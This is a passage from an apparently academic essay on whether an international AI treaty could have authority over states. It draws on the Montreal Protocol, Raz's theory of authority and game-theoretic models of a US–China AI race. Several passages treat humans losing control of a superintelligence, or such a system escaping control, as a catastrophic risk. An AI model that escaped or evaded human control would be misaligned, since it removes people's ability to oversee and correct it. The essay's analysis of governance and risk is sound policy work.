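At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the largest consumers. The London Amendment (UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990) replaced that condition with the two separate majorities. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice. If they weighted votes by computing power, a state with more than half of the world's computing power would have a veto. If they copied the London rule, other states could outvote that state, and it might refuse to join.

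The parties have used the adjustment procedure to change specific obligations. Adjustments they adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered a figure from 3.1 to 2.8 in the controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which industry used as substitutes for more harmful chemicals. A government that had accepted 3.1 now had a legal duty to meet a stricter standard because a meeting had decided on it. Such a decision is a directive to states, and a treaty body could change a limit on AI training in the same way.

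The parties can use this power only to adjust the figures for chemicals that the protocol already controls. They need a different procedure to add a new chemical. Under the London Amendment, a state that has not agreed to the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. An AI treaty on this model might let a majority lower the limit on training but not add a new limit, such as one on the number of copies of a model that a company may run.

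The protocol is also weaker evidence than it may seem of what states would tolerate. The parties must seek consensus before they vote, so an adjustment that binds every party may have been adopted without overruling any of them. Universal ratification shows that governments will join a treaty under which a majority could overrule them, but not that a powerful government would obey if a majority did so over a technology as valuable as AI.

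### The people behind the state

Even when it is clear who issues a directive to a state, it may be unclear whose reasons the directive has to serve. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noticed that somebody's motives and feelings must stand behind a state's moral convictions. He wrote that the question of whose they were "need not detain us here", but anyone who applies Raz's test to a state has to answer it.

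Samantha Besson, an international lawyer, answers that the reasons belong to people. She says theorists should "lift the state veil" and treat the individual as "the ultimate subject of authority in international law". When international law imposes a duty on a state, she argues, individuals bear the burden. A limit on AI training could put engineers out of work and make patients wait longer for a drug, and taxpayers would fund the inspectors. If the state broke the limit and owed compensation, taxpayers would probably fund that too. National and international law also claim authority over the same people, so both have to be justifiable to them. In *Sovereignty International Law and Democracy*, she adds that thinking of a state as an individual obscures much of what is at stake in disputes about international law's legitimacy.

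One difficulty is that individuals have different reasons. In a country of 80 million people, a few thousand shareholders might become rich if the government approved a company's oversized training run, while everyone else would bear a little of the risk. If authority depended on each person's own reasons, the treaty might have authority over a retired teacher but not over the shareholders, and the government would not know whether to refuse permission.

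Besson avoids much of this difficulty by basing legal authority on coordination. She adopts the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that a question is of common concern to a group if it is better for the group to accept a single answer than for each member to deal with it alone. How to limit dangerous AI training is such a question. The shareholders would profit from their own company's training run, but runs by a hundred other companies could kill them, so they too have reason to want a common limit.

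Besson's argument is about whose reasons count, and it allows the state and its people to have different duties. In her example of genocide, a state's obligation to prevent the crime differs in content from an individual's obligation. Under an AI treaty, a state might have a duty to license and inspect data centres, and a company would then have a duty under national law not to train a model without a licence. The state's duty would survive a change of government, because the treaty binds the state and not just the ministers who signed it.

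Scherz describes two views of the state. In the first, the state is an institution that exists to serve its citizens, and its reasons come from theirs. In the second, the state is its citizens, either as a collection of individuals or as a single people with collective interests, such as economic growth. Scherz finds the idea of a single people too simple because it ignores conflicts within a population and overlooks groups, such as indigenous peoples, that do not coincide with a state.

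These views have different implications for an authoritarian government. Such a government might want to train a very large model to monitor its citizens and predict protests, even though an AI treaty forbids the training run. The model would help the ruling party stay in power, but most of the population would be freer and slightly safer without it.

If the state is an institution that serves its citizens, the ruling party's wish to stay in power is not one of the state's reasons. The treaty could help the state act on its reasons even if it frustrated everyone in the cabinet. The same is true if the state is a collection of individuals, because those individuals have duties to respect one another and people abroad.

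If the state is a single people, the government can more easily defend the run by insisting that the model would make the nation rich and secure. The interests of the citizens it wants to monitor would not count separately. The government still could not ignore foreigners, since Scherz holds that one people has duties to others. The treaty might therefore have authority over the run because the run endangers other countries, but not because of what the model would do to the government's own citizens.

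The institutional picture suits an AI treaty best. An AI catastrophe would be terrible because of what it did to people, and the survival of a ruling party matters far less. But foreign governments could abuse this picture by claiming to know what another country's population needs. A rival that wanted to cripple another country's AI industry, for example, would have reason to claim that it was protecting the people there. Scherz endorses Dorothea Gaedeke's warning that outsiders who refuse to treat an undemocratic state as an equal, and ignore its views, may come to dominate its people.

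An AI treaty could also enrich dictators. Scherz mentions Leif Wenar's criticism of rules that let whoever controls a territory by force sell its natural resources. The Montreal Protocol lets one party transfer part of its permitted production to another. If an AI treaty let states transfer training allowances in the same way, a dictator could sell his country's allowance to a foreign company and keep the money. Such a treaty would need conditions on who could sell an allowance and where the proceeds went.

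### States with more expertise than the treaty body

On Raz's account, an authority can bind some of its subjects and not others, so a treaty might bind only some states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this could support the familiar claim that rules on the use of force do not bind the United States because it should be free to use its immense capabilities in the cause of justice. Poorer states could similarly argue that they are exempt from trade or environmental rules that burden them too heavily.

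The state with the best AI scientists could claim that an AI treaty does not bind it, much as the state's drug rules did not bind the expert pharmacologist. Suppose the treaty body reviews proposed training runs and judges their safety correctly in 85 per cent of cases. A state with few experts would be right in 60 per cent on its own, so it does better by following the body. The leading AI state would be right in 90 per cent on its own, so it seems to do worse by following the body.

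The leading state may be more accurate than the treaty body on average but still be biased about its own runs. Suppose it assesses 80 foreign runs and 20 of its own. It judges 76 of the foreign runs correctly but only 14 of its own, because it badly wants to approve them. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. The treaty body's is only 85 per cent, but at that rate it would judge 17 of the 20 domestic runs correctly. The leading state should therefore follow the body on its own runs, which are the only ones it has the power to permit, and its exemption would cover only the runs that other governments decide on.

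These figures are invented, and a government with independent scientists might judge its own runs as accurately as anyone else's, which would support the exemption. But some of a country's experts may work for the company asking for permission, and a government that relies on their assessment also takes on the company's bias.

A state's expertise helps much less when the purpose of a directive is coordination. Suppose the leading state wants to exceed a common limit with a run that it correctly estimates has only a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster. If it goes ahead, four less careful states decide that the limit no longer protects them from falling behind, and each carries out a run with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Their four runs add about 400 times as much risk as the original run. Even if the leading state knows far more about AI models than the treaty body does, it can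 secure the other states' restraint only by keeping to the limit itself.

A claim to exemption could still succeed if other states had already abandoned the limit, as with the forgotten river law, or if they would not respond to the leading state's run. But a government that wants to exceed a limit will find it easy to believe that nobody will follow its example.

Most limits on training would serve both purposes, since they would reflect an expert estimate of danger and give states a common standard. If the leading state's scientists, with their superior expertise, conclude that the limit is too loose, the state can hold its own developers to a lower one without undermining anyone else's restraint. The Montreal Protocol, for example, expressly lets parties take stricter measures than it requires. If the scientists conclude that the limit is too strict, the state should still keep to it until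 the parties raise it.

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who has applied Raz's theory to international law, rejects the idea that the United States is exempt from that law. In a passage that Scherz quotes, he argues that states have reasons to respect and promote the self-determination of other peoples. He finds it difficult to see how they could do so without "a network of international legal norms that is universally binding". A powerful state may follow some of its other reasons better by acting alone, but it would follow this one less well that way.

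This reply also applies well to dangerous AI training. A government that approves a run with a chance of killing people everywhere has decided how much risk people in every other country will bear. Having scientists who can calculate the risk does not give it the right to make that decision. But the argument supports universal limits on what states may impose on one another, and it is less persuasive for a technical directive that affects nobody abroad, such as a rule on how a state must test software for its own tax office. Scherz notes that Tasioulas himself accepts the general idea that, on Raz's test, authority can vary between subjects and between subject matters.

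Scherz allows that an institution may have authority over human rights and not over trade, but she denies that it can have authority over only some of its member states. She bases authority on a duty to respect people's equal autonomy, which applies to all states alike, so greater skill does not release a state from it. She also argues that an institution that bound only some states would be unreliable for everyone. And she worries about equality, because states in the global North created many international institutions and still have great influence in them. If authority could vary by state, an institution that improved the conduct of dictatorships more than that of democracies might have authority only over the dictatorships, and its founders could exempt themselves.

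Scherz's point about reliability is strong where states need to coordinate, and Raz could accept it without changing his theory. A state that needs others to keep to a limit has a reason to preserve the institution that maintains the limit, and this reason counts under the normal justification thesis. Her point is weaker as an argument against all variation. If an exemption would have bad effects, a state has a reason not to use it, but where those effects are small, the reason may be small too. Her principle also has the awkward consequence that a treaty body has authority over all its members or none. If inspectors from an otherwise excellent body regularly leaked one member's secrets to its rivals, that member might have good reason not to let them in, while every other member still did better by cooperating.

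States can have different duties under a treaty even if it binds them equally. The London Amendment let a developing country delay compliance with the ozone controls for ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. An AI treaty could similarly give states with few technical staff more time to set up inspections. The leading AI state could also ask for a special clause, but only during the negotiations, when the other states could still refuse.

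## Whether an AI pact helps states follow reasons they already have

A treaty can help a state follow only the reasons it already has. The most important reason for limiting AI training is that states should not expose people to a serious chance of catastrophe. Every government seems to have this reason, since governments have duties to protect their own people and not to endanger anyone else's. Nobody thinks it would be acceptable for an AI system to kill most of humanity. People disagree about whether that could happen, how likely it is and how much a state should give up to prevent it.

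### The evidence of danger

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways in which a race between the United States and China could end badly. The country that started the race might lose it. Fear of losing could start a war, especially if one side thought its nuclear submarines could soon be found and destroyed by the other's superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being. People could also lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers but not the third.

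Nobody has built a superintelligence, so much of the evidence about losing control of one is expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. They also report that between 38 and 51.4 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. They settle on a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a state races to build superintelligence, based on figures like these.

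That figure is a rough compromise between answers to different questions, and its authors acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. People who build AI models are not necessarily good at forecasting how the models will affect the world, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The surveys do show that the fear is common among people who know the technology well.

The sceptics have serious arguments too. Some doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems design better AI systems. Others point out that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If the sceptics are right, states would have more time to correct their mistakes and less to gain from being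 first. But someone who accepts all this could still worry about an AI model that helped terrorists design a virus.

A government can think experts greatly overestimate the risk of an AI training run and still have a strong reason to limit it. Suppose most experts think a run has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8 million. A government that believes the experts have overestimated the risk a hundredfold should still expect 80,000 deaths, which is a strong reason not to approve the run unless it would bring very large benefits, such as medicines that would save more than 80,000 lives. If the experts have overestimated the risk a millionfold, the expected number of deaths is 8, and the case for stopping the run is weak.

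### Governments that deny the danger

On Raz's view, reasons do not depend on what people believe, so a government's claim that the danger is imaginary, and that the pact therefore does nothing for it, does not settle the matter. Raz's example in *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish version of his 2006 article, is a man who leaves because he is afraid of missing the last bus. He can call this his reason for leaving without committing himself to the claim that he really had such a reason. Krehoff borrows a starker case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a woman mixes tonic with poison that she takes to be gin. Her belief explains why she drinks it, but objectively she has a reason not to.

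By the same logic, a government that dismisses AI risk may still have a strong reason to limit training, and a government may have no such reason if the model it fears is harmless.

Raz's test is hard to apply to catastrophes because nobody knows in advance whether a particular training run will end in disaster. If only an actual disaster could count against a run, a state would have had no reason to avoid one that happened to end well, and nobody could apply the test until it was too late. Raz's remarks about ordinary dangers suggest a better reading, on which the risk itself counts. He wrote in 1985 that a person who recklessly engages in a risky activity acts wrongly every time, "harming or risking others", in contrast to acts that matter only when many people do them. A drunk driver who gets home safely still had a reason not to drive. Whatever he believed about his driving, the risk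 to others depended on evidence he could have considered, such as how much he had drunk. Likewise, a government cannot get rid of its reason to limit AI by refusing to read its scientists' reports.

The political philosopher Fabienne Peter objects that facts of this kind cannot settle political disputes. According to Scherz, she argues that a judgement about legitimacy is supposed to help people decide which institutions to comply with. If one government thinks the facts require a limit and another thinks they don't, telling both that legitimacy depends on the facts doesn't help them decide whether to comply.

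Peter thinks Raz's account works better if legitimacy depends on justified beliefs about the facts, and Raz's knowability condition supports that reading. But she doubts that this solves the problem. She argues that, except in extreme cases such as decisions that promote slavery or genocide, nobody has sufficiently justified beliefs about what should be done on most complex political questions. Where such beliefs are lacking, she would base legitimacy on people's wills. Scherz agrees that people's own perspectives matter, but would consider them even where there is enough evidence.

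Peter's objection is strong against the claim that the evidence proves a particular limit is right. The surveys cannot show whether the risk is 3 per cent or 15 per cent. Two governments that agreed on the risk could still reasonably disagree about how much of it to accept for the sake of better medicine.

The objection is weaker against the claim that states have a reason to accept some limit. Imposing even a 1 per cent chance of death on everyone in the world for a commercial advantage would be outrageous, so governments can forbid a run that carries this risk without agreeing on whether the chance is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. If nobody can prove which limit is right, a government that denies the danger cannot prove its view either, so it has less ground for insisting on its own judgement and more reason to accept a limit that states choose by a fair vote.

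### Two games

Even if every government accepted that the danger was real, one that held back might do badly if a rival raced ahead. Two simple games show when a pact could help. In each, two states choose whether to hold back from dangerous AI training or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a state.

| What the states do | First game | Second game |
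|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the first game, a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because 4 is better than 3. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because 2 is better than 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 2/3.

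Suppose each state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 2 and racing has an expected value of 2.5, so both race, and each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. If a pact raises each state's estimate to 90 per cent, holding back is worth 3.6 and racing is worth 2.9, so both hold back and each gets 4. The pact has helped each state do what it already had reason to do, even though nobody involved in the pact knows more about AI than the states do.

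A critic could say that the pact is useful but has no authority, since a state that trusted its rival would hold back out of self-interest anyway. But trust is fragile if each government keeps acting on its own latest estimate. If each state's intelligence service had an independent one-in-ten chance every year of wrongly reporting that the other side was cheating, the chance that neither raised a false alarm in ten years would be only about 12 per cent. A government that raced after a false alarm would give its rival a reason to race. Both would do better to treat the limit as binding until a treaty body confirmed a breach, provided that body was more reliable than their own services.

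The second game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing yields 5 and holding back yields 4. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and holding back yields nothing. A self-interested state should therefore race whatever it expects its rival to do, and more trust only raises its expected payoff from racing. The parties could change this by imposing a penalty of 1.5 for racing. Racing would then yield 3.5 if the rival held back and 0.5 if it raced, so a state should hold back if its rival was more likely than not to do the same. But the penalty would work as any threat does, by giving the state a prudential reason to comply.

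The second game also looks different if a state has reasons to care about people in the other country. Let *w* be the weight that the other state's payoff ought to have in its decision. At *w* = 0, foreigners count for nothing, and at *w* = 1, they count as much as the state's own people. The four outcomes now have these values for a state:

- both hold back: 4 + 4*w*;
- it races alone: 5;
- it holds back alone: 5*w*;
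- both race: 2 + 2*w*.

If the rival holds back, the state should do the same when 4 + 4*w* is more than 5, or when *w* is above 1/4. If the rival races, the state should still hold back when 5*w* is more than 2 + 2*w*, or when *w* is above 2/3. Racing is therefore always best when *w* is below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the state has the same kind of trust problem as in the first game. At *w* = 1/2, for example, it should hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1/3. Above 2/3, it should hold back whatever its rival does.

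Whether the pact has authority in the second game therefore depends on which reasons count. A pact that requires a state to give up a profitable race doesn't help the state follow its reasons if they concern only itself, but it can if the state has a duty to give foreigners' lives even half the weight of its own citizens' lives.

On Raz's account, *w* represents how much foreigners should matter to the state, which may be far more than they matter to its ministers. But *p* depends partly on how much the rival's ministers care. A state could have a duty to give foreigners a weight of 1/2 and still have no reason to hold back if it knew that its rival's ministers gave foreigners no weight and would certainly race.

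The pact would most help a state between 1/4 and 2/3. A state above 2/3 already ought to hold back, so a pact adds little except a shared definition of which runs are dangerous.

On this calculation, a state should sometimes hold back even when its rival races, which may seem absurd. The reason is that the calculation counts the rival's 5 as a benefit, even if the rival gains it by dominating the state that held back. If the rival's gain from racing alone counted as only 2, holding back alone would be worth 2*w*. Racing too would be worth 2 + 2*w*, which is always more, so the state should race whenever it is sure that its rival will. This correction seems reasonable, but the state would have to apply it to its own gains as well. If part of the 5 it hopes to win is power over other people, and the correct figure is 3, then the state was in the first game from the start.

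Scherz argues that self-regarding reasons cannot ground political authority, so she would question whether self-interest could give a pact authority even in the first game. But a government's payoffs, unlike those of the man with the bad knee, are mostly benefits and harms to its citizens, to whom it has duties. Scherz also holds that the reasons of states concern individuals inside and outside their borders, which leaves few reasons that belong to the state alone. A government that wrecked a working pact in the first game would therefore wrong its own people, even if the interests of foreigners did not count.

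Raz shared Finnis's doubts about game theory as a guide to moral decisions. Game theory can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but somebody still has to decide whose interests those payoffs include.

### Which game the AI race resembles

People who want the United States to race usually argue that the first country to build a superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that assumption for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing a mistake. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat a great power's army would also be a mortal threat to the state that built it, if that state lost control. And if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to take over their own country.

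Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the first game. Suppose each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if the chance that its rival will cooperate is greater than one in nine. Even an unreliable inspection system might therefore create enough trust to sustain a pact. But Katzke and Futerman chose these payoffs to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured the real ones.

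They also claim that the trust a state needs falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual racing widens, but this is not always true. If the payoff for holding back together in the first game rose from 4 to 10, and the payoff for racing alone rose from 3 to 9, the threshold would still be 2/3. The threshold falls when racing alone becomes less attractive compared with joint restraint, or when a state loses less by holding back while the other side races. An AI disaster might not reduce that loss, because a state that had held back would suffer from its rival's disaster too.

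One of their examples shows how a state that fully understood the danger could still race. In it, the United States believes that it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it built a superintelligence. If it does not build one, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which it considers equally bad. It therefore prefers to build one, because a 10 per cent chance of ruin is better than a 20 per cent chance.

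This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that foreign domination is as bad as the end of humanity. Suppose Chinese engineers would also lose control in 10 per cent of cases. The 20 per cent chance of a Chinese superintelligence then consists of a 2 per cent chance of lost control and an 18 per cent chance of domination. If domination is a third as bad as losing control, the combined risk is equivalent to an 8 per cent chance of losing control, and the United States should hold back. A pact that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 per cent to 5 per cent could also give the United States reason to hold back, even if it still considered domination as bad as the end of humanity.

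*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal pace or faster, with less attention to risk. The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk, the countries are likely to speed up, even though both might be better off if they slowed down together. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

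Some of the disagreement comes from the different choices the two games offer. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the countries will build AGI, so restraint can only affect who builds it and how carefully. Katzke and Futerman let both states choose not to build a superintelligence. Their game is closer to a long moratorium on large training runs, while Abraham and colleagues' game is closer to an agreement on safety testing. The same two governments could face a trust problem over one treaty and a prisoner's dilemma over the other.

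Roussel and colleagues include both possibilities in one model. They measure the cost of losing control against the benefit of winning the race safely, and vary how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. They identify four situations, which they call worlds:

- *Safe Harmony*: the cost of losing control is so high that both states pause whatever the other does.
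- *Trust*: each pauses if it expects the other to.
- *Preemption*: both race because they fear the other's victory more than they fear disaster.
- *Subversion*: the leading state pauses, but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Their formulas allow a rough calculation for two equally capable states in a race where the winner takes everything. At the lower of their two illustrative levels of uncertainty, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause whatever the other does. Between those figures, the states have a trust problem. If the technology is twice as uncertain, the figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less confident that cutting corners will win the race.

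The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It also treats the race as a single decision that ends once somebody wins, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The Subversion world is a particular worry for a pact because the leading state could have every reason to obey the limit while the state behind it had a selfish reason to cheat. An appeal to mutual self-interest would then persuade only the leading state.

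The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, helps show how the kind of game states face depends on their values. In its model, both sides get zero if nobody builds a superintelligence, and a side that builds one alone either wins or causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad the catastrophe is, building alone is a mistake when the chance of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a trust problem, which game theorists call a stag hunt, when the chance of catastrophe is above the threshold, and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below.

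The essay's author thinks a ratio of 9 is conservative. One commenter replied that winning might be far more valuable than this suggests, for instance to a leader who expected superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. This might explain why a leader would race, but it would be a terrible justification for putting everyone else at risk.

Expert surveys cannot settle whether a state faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust problem, because they estimate only the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, a self-interested state faces a trust problem only when the risk exceeds 10 per cent, so at 5 per cent it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that victory is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and that the state gives the other side's interests half the weight of its own. Victory is then worth only 0.5 to the state, while catastrophe,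 a loss of 9 for each side, counts as a loss of 13.5. The threshold drops to about 3.6 per cent, and the same 5 per cent risk now creates a trust problem. A pact could then help the state follow its reasons, even though the evidence about AI has not changed.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who believe AI could give a state a decisive advantage, since an AI powerful enough to guarantee victory would also be very dangerous to lose control of. Someone who expects only moderate military gains from AI can reject their premise, but also has less to fear from falling behind and so a weaker reason to race.

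Governments' beliefs still determine how much they can trust each other, even if those beliefs don't determine their reasons. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. More recent statements suggest otherwise. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may be underestimating the chance that China would keep to a limit.

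### Instructions that work without authority

Coordinating people does not seem to be enough for authority, which would otherwise be very easy to acquire. Read literally, the normal justification thesis implies that even the passenger in Enoch's emergency example has authority for a few seconds, because the others do better by following her shout than by each choosing a side. Enoch's view that she has no authority seems more natural.

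A limit on AI could work like her shout. Suppose a newspaper proposes a limit on training during a crisis, and every government adopts it because it is the only limit they have all heard of. Each government now has a reason to keep to the limit as long as the others do, but the newspaper has no authority over any of them.

The difference would appear when the limit needed revising. If the newspaper proposed a lower figure a year later and a rival paper proposed a higher one, each government would have to guess which figure most other governments would follow. If they had agreed in advance that a treaty body would make all revisions, each would have a reason to adopt the body's new figure because the body had chosen it. The treaty body would then be much closer to having authority than the newspaper is, although the states must also have a sufficiently important reason to coordinate.

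### When other states stop complying

The reason to coordinate can also disappear, as with the forgotten river law. Raz wrote that in cases like the barbecue ban, whether a person has a reason to obey, and how strong that reason is, depends on "general conformity, or the likelihood of it". In the first game, if a pact's only service is to give states a common limit, a state no longer has a reason to obey it once the other side's chance of compliance falls below 2/3.

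Unlike one more barbecue on ruined grass, one more dangerous AI training run still adds risk. If nine states have each carried out a run with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, a tenth such run adds almost as much risk as the first did. A state would therefore still have a reason to avoid reckless runs if the pact collapsed. But it would lose its reason to stop at the treaty's exact limit when its own scientists had good evidence that a slightly larger run was safe. In some cases, the danger of falling behind might also then outweigh its reason for caution.

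The pact could keep its authority after one breach. If a state with three small data centres cheated, the others could still protect themselves by keeping to the limit. A large secret project in the United States or China would be much more serious, but the other side might still have reason to keep complying for a while. Raz mentions that obeying a forgotten law can at least stop others from misunderstanding one's behaviour. A government that kept to the limit for six months after a breach could show that it wanted to restore the pact and was not preparing a race of its own.

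A new pact has no record of compliance, but on Raz's wording, likely conformity can be enough. The parties could also agree that no limit applies until both the United States and China have ratified. Neither would then have to hold back alone, and each would know that its own ratification could bring the other's duties into force. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar device, in which one state credibly commits to cooperate provided the other does.

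### Alternatives to the pact

A pact easily looks good when compared with an uncontrolled race. Raz's later wording of his thesis also requires comparing it with whatever else the state could do.

A government could, for example, prepare for advanced AI without trying to slow it down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or restrict its pace.

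Suppose this strategy is worth 3 to a state in the first game, whatever its rival does. If the rival has a 70 per cent chance of keeping to the pact, following the pact is worth 2.8 and racing without preparation is worth 2.7. The pact is then better than an ordinary race but worse than preparation. It is better than preparation only if the rival's chance of complying is above 75 per cent.

States don't have to choose between them, however. A state with good defences has less to lose if its rival cheats. If preparation raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1 in the first game, the confidence a state needed that its rival would hold back would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But preparation could also make a race less frightening. If it also raised each state's payoff in a race from 2 to 3, the threshold would return to 2/3. The best preparations for a pact would therefore help a state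 that held back alone more than they helped states in a race.

Preparation also works better against some dangers than others. Secure computer networks would help against a rival's cyberattacks, but they might do nothing against a superintelligence that had escaped human control. A government that relied on preparation alone would still expose foreigners to the risk from its own training runs.

States could also agree to a narrower pact. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would fail because the same general-purpose models have both military and civilian uses and will spread throughout the economy. They have more hope for a treaty limited to superintelligence projects, which would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. If they are right, a state might do better under a ban on a few very large training runs than under a broad code that inspectors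 could not apply.

A broader pact can keep its authority even when a better design exists. A small state cannot replace a treaty that 100 countries follow with one that exists only in a research paper. If it left, it would not get the better treaty, and its departure might start a race. The United States or China might be able to persuade the others to adopt the better treaty. Until the others agreed, however, even these two states would have to compare the existing limit with the likely results of abandoning it.

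## What a state may decide for itself and what it must be able to check

A pact that would help a state act on its reasons can still lack authority over that state. It fails Raz's independence condition if the state should decide the matter for itself, and his knowability condition if the state has no reliable way to tell that the pact helps.

### Reasons for deciding for oneself

Raz thought that people sometimes have good reason to rely on their own judgement even when somebody else's is better. Parents let their children make more decisions as they grow up, although the parents would often choose better, because people often have only themselves to rely on. Some choices, such as marriage in cultures where people choose their own spouses, also count only if a person makes them himself. Raz added that people are not wholly themselves if agents, machines or superiors make too many of their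 decisions.

A state has no childhood or personality, so its independence must matter for the sake of the people who live in it. Without that independence, they could lose collective self-determination, which is a people's ability to run its common affairs.

The need for self-reliance applies to states too. A government that left every judgement about AI safety to a treaty body might let its own experts go, and would then struggle to make those judgements itself if the body collapsed or fell under a rival's influence. But a state can maintain its expertise without making the final decision. Its scientists could assess each proposed training run before the treaty body announced its decision, then compare the results. The state could also make its own decisions where mistakes wouldn't endanger people in other countries, much as parents let children practise on decisions that don't put others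 at risk.

Choosing a constitution is a little like choosing a spouse, in that it matters that people make the choice themselves. Foreign experts might write a better constitution than a country's own politicians, but if they imposed it, the people would not have governed themselves on the question that matters most to self-government. Whether a computer may help decide criminal sentences is a similar question, because it is partly about what citizens want a trial to be. A training run that could cause a catastrophe abroad is different, because endangering people elsewhere does not make a country more self-governing.

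Raz's remark about having too many decisions made by others is a warning about the total number of such decisions. A country can hand over the regulation of aircraft, then medicines, then chemicals, and remain self-governing. It could be harder to hand over the regulation of AI and remain self-governing, because AI may be involved in most of what a government does. A treaty body with power over anything that used AI would have a say in schools, courts, hospitals and the army. Even if each of its directives were sensible, citizens could end up with very little to vote on.

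These arguments are weaker for a dictatorship. If a general decides everything, his freedom to ignore a treaty body gives his subjects no more control over their common affairs. But being ruled by foreigners wouldn't give them control either, so his bad government does not by itself entitle anyone else to decide in his place.

### The accident scene

In other situations, people have a duty to let someone else decide. At the scene of an accident, saving lives may depend on everyone recognising one person as in charge of the rescue. Raz held that the others should then yield to someone capable of doing the job. He thought politics contained many less dramatic cases like this, in which people can best secure an important good for themselves and others by accepting an authority that coordinates them. Accepting it doesn't threaten their ability to lead lives of their own.

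A bystander who insisted on moving the injured his own way because he valued thinking for himself would have his priorities badly wrong. The same is true of a government that claims a sovereign right to approve a training run that could kill people everywhere.

Still, governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, whereas everyone at an accident can see the wreck. A rescue is also usually over within hours, and the authority of the person in charge ends with it. A treaty body might direct states for decades, and others usually recognize that an emergency has ended before the officials with emergency powers do. Raz's example supports authority over the measures that prevent a catastrophe for as long as the danger lasts, but not a general power over AI.

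### Which AI rules pass the independence condition

Raz's discussion of medicines suggests a way to sort the rules in an AI treaty. A citizen loses little by letting experts decide which drugs are safe, because their decision doesn't make him take any. But he may well feel that he should decide for himself whether to undergo a treatment.

A limit on dangerous AI training is the clearest case for common authority. It leaves a country free to decide what to do with models below the limit, and much of the harm it prevents would fall on people in other countries.

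The reasons that justify the limit also justify inspection, but only as much as is needed to check the limit. Inspectors may need to know how many AI chips a military data centre contains and how much computation the chips have done, but not the plans of the submarine the navy is designing there. If a treaty body ordered the government to hand over those plans, the order would probably fail the independence condition, even if the body promised to keep them safe.

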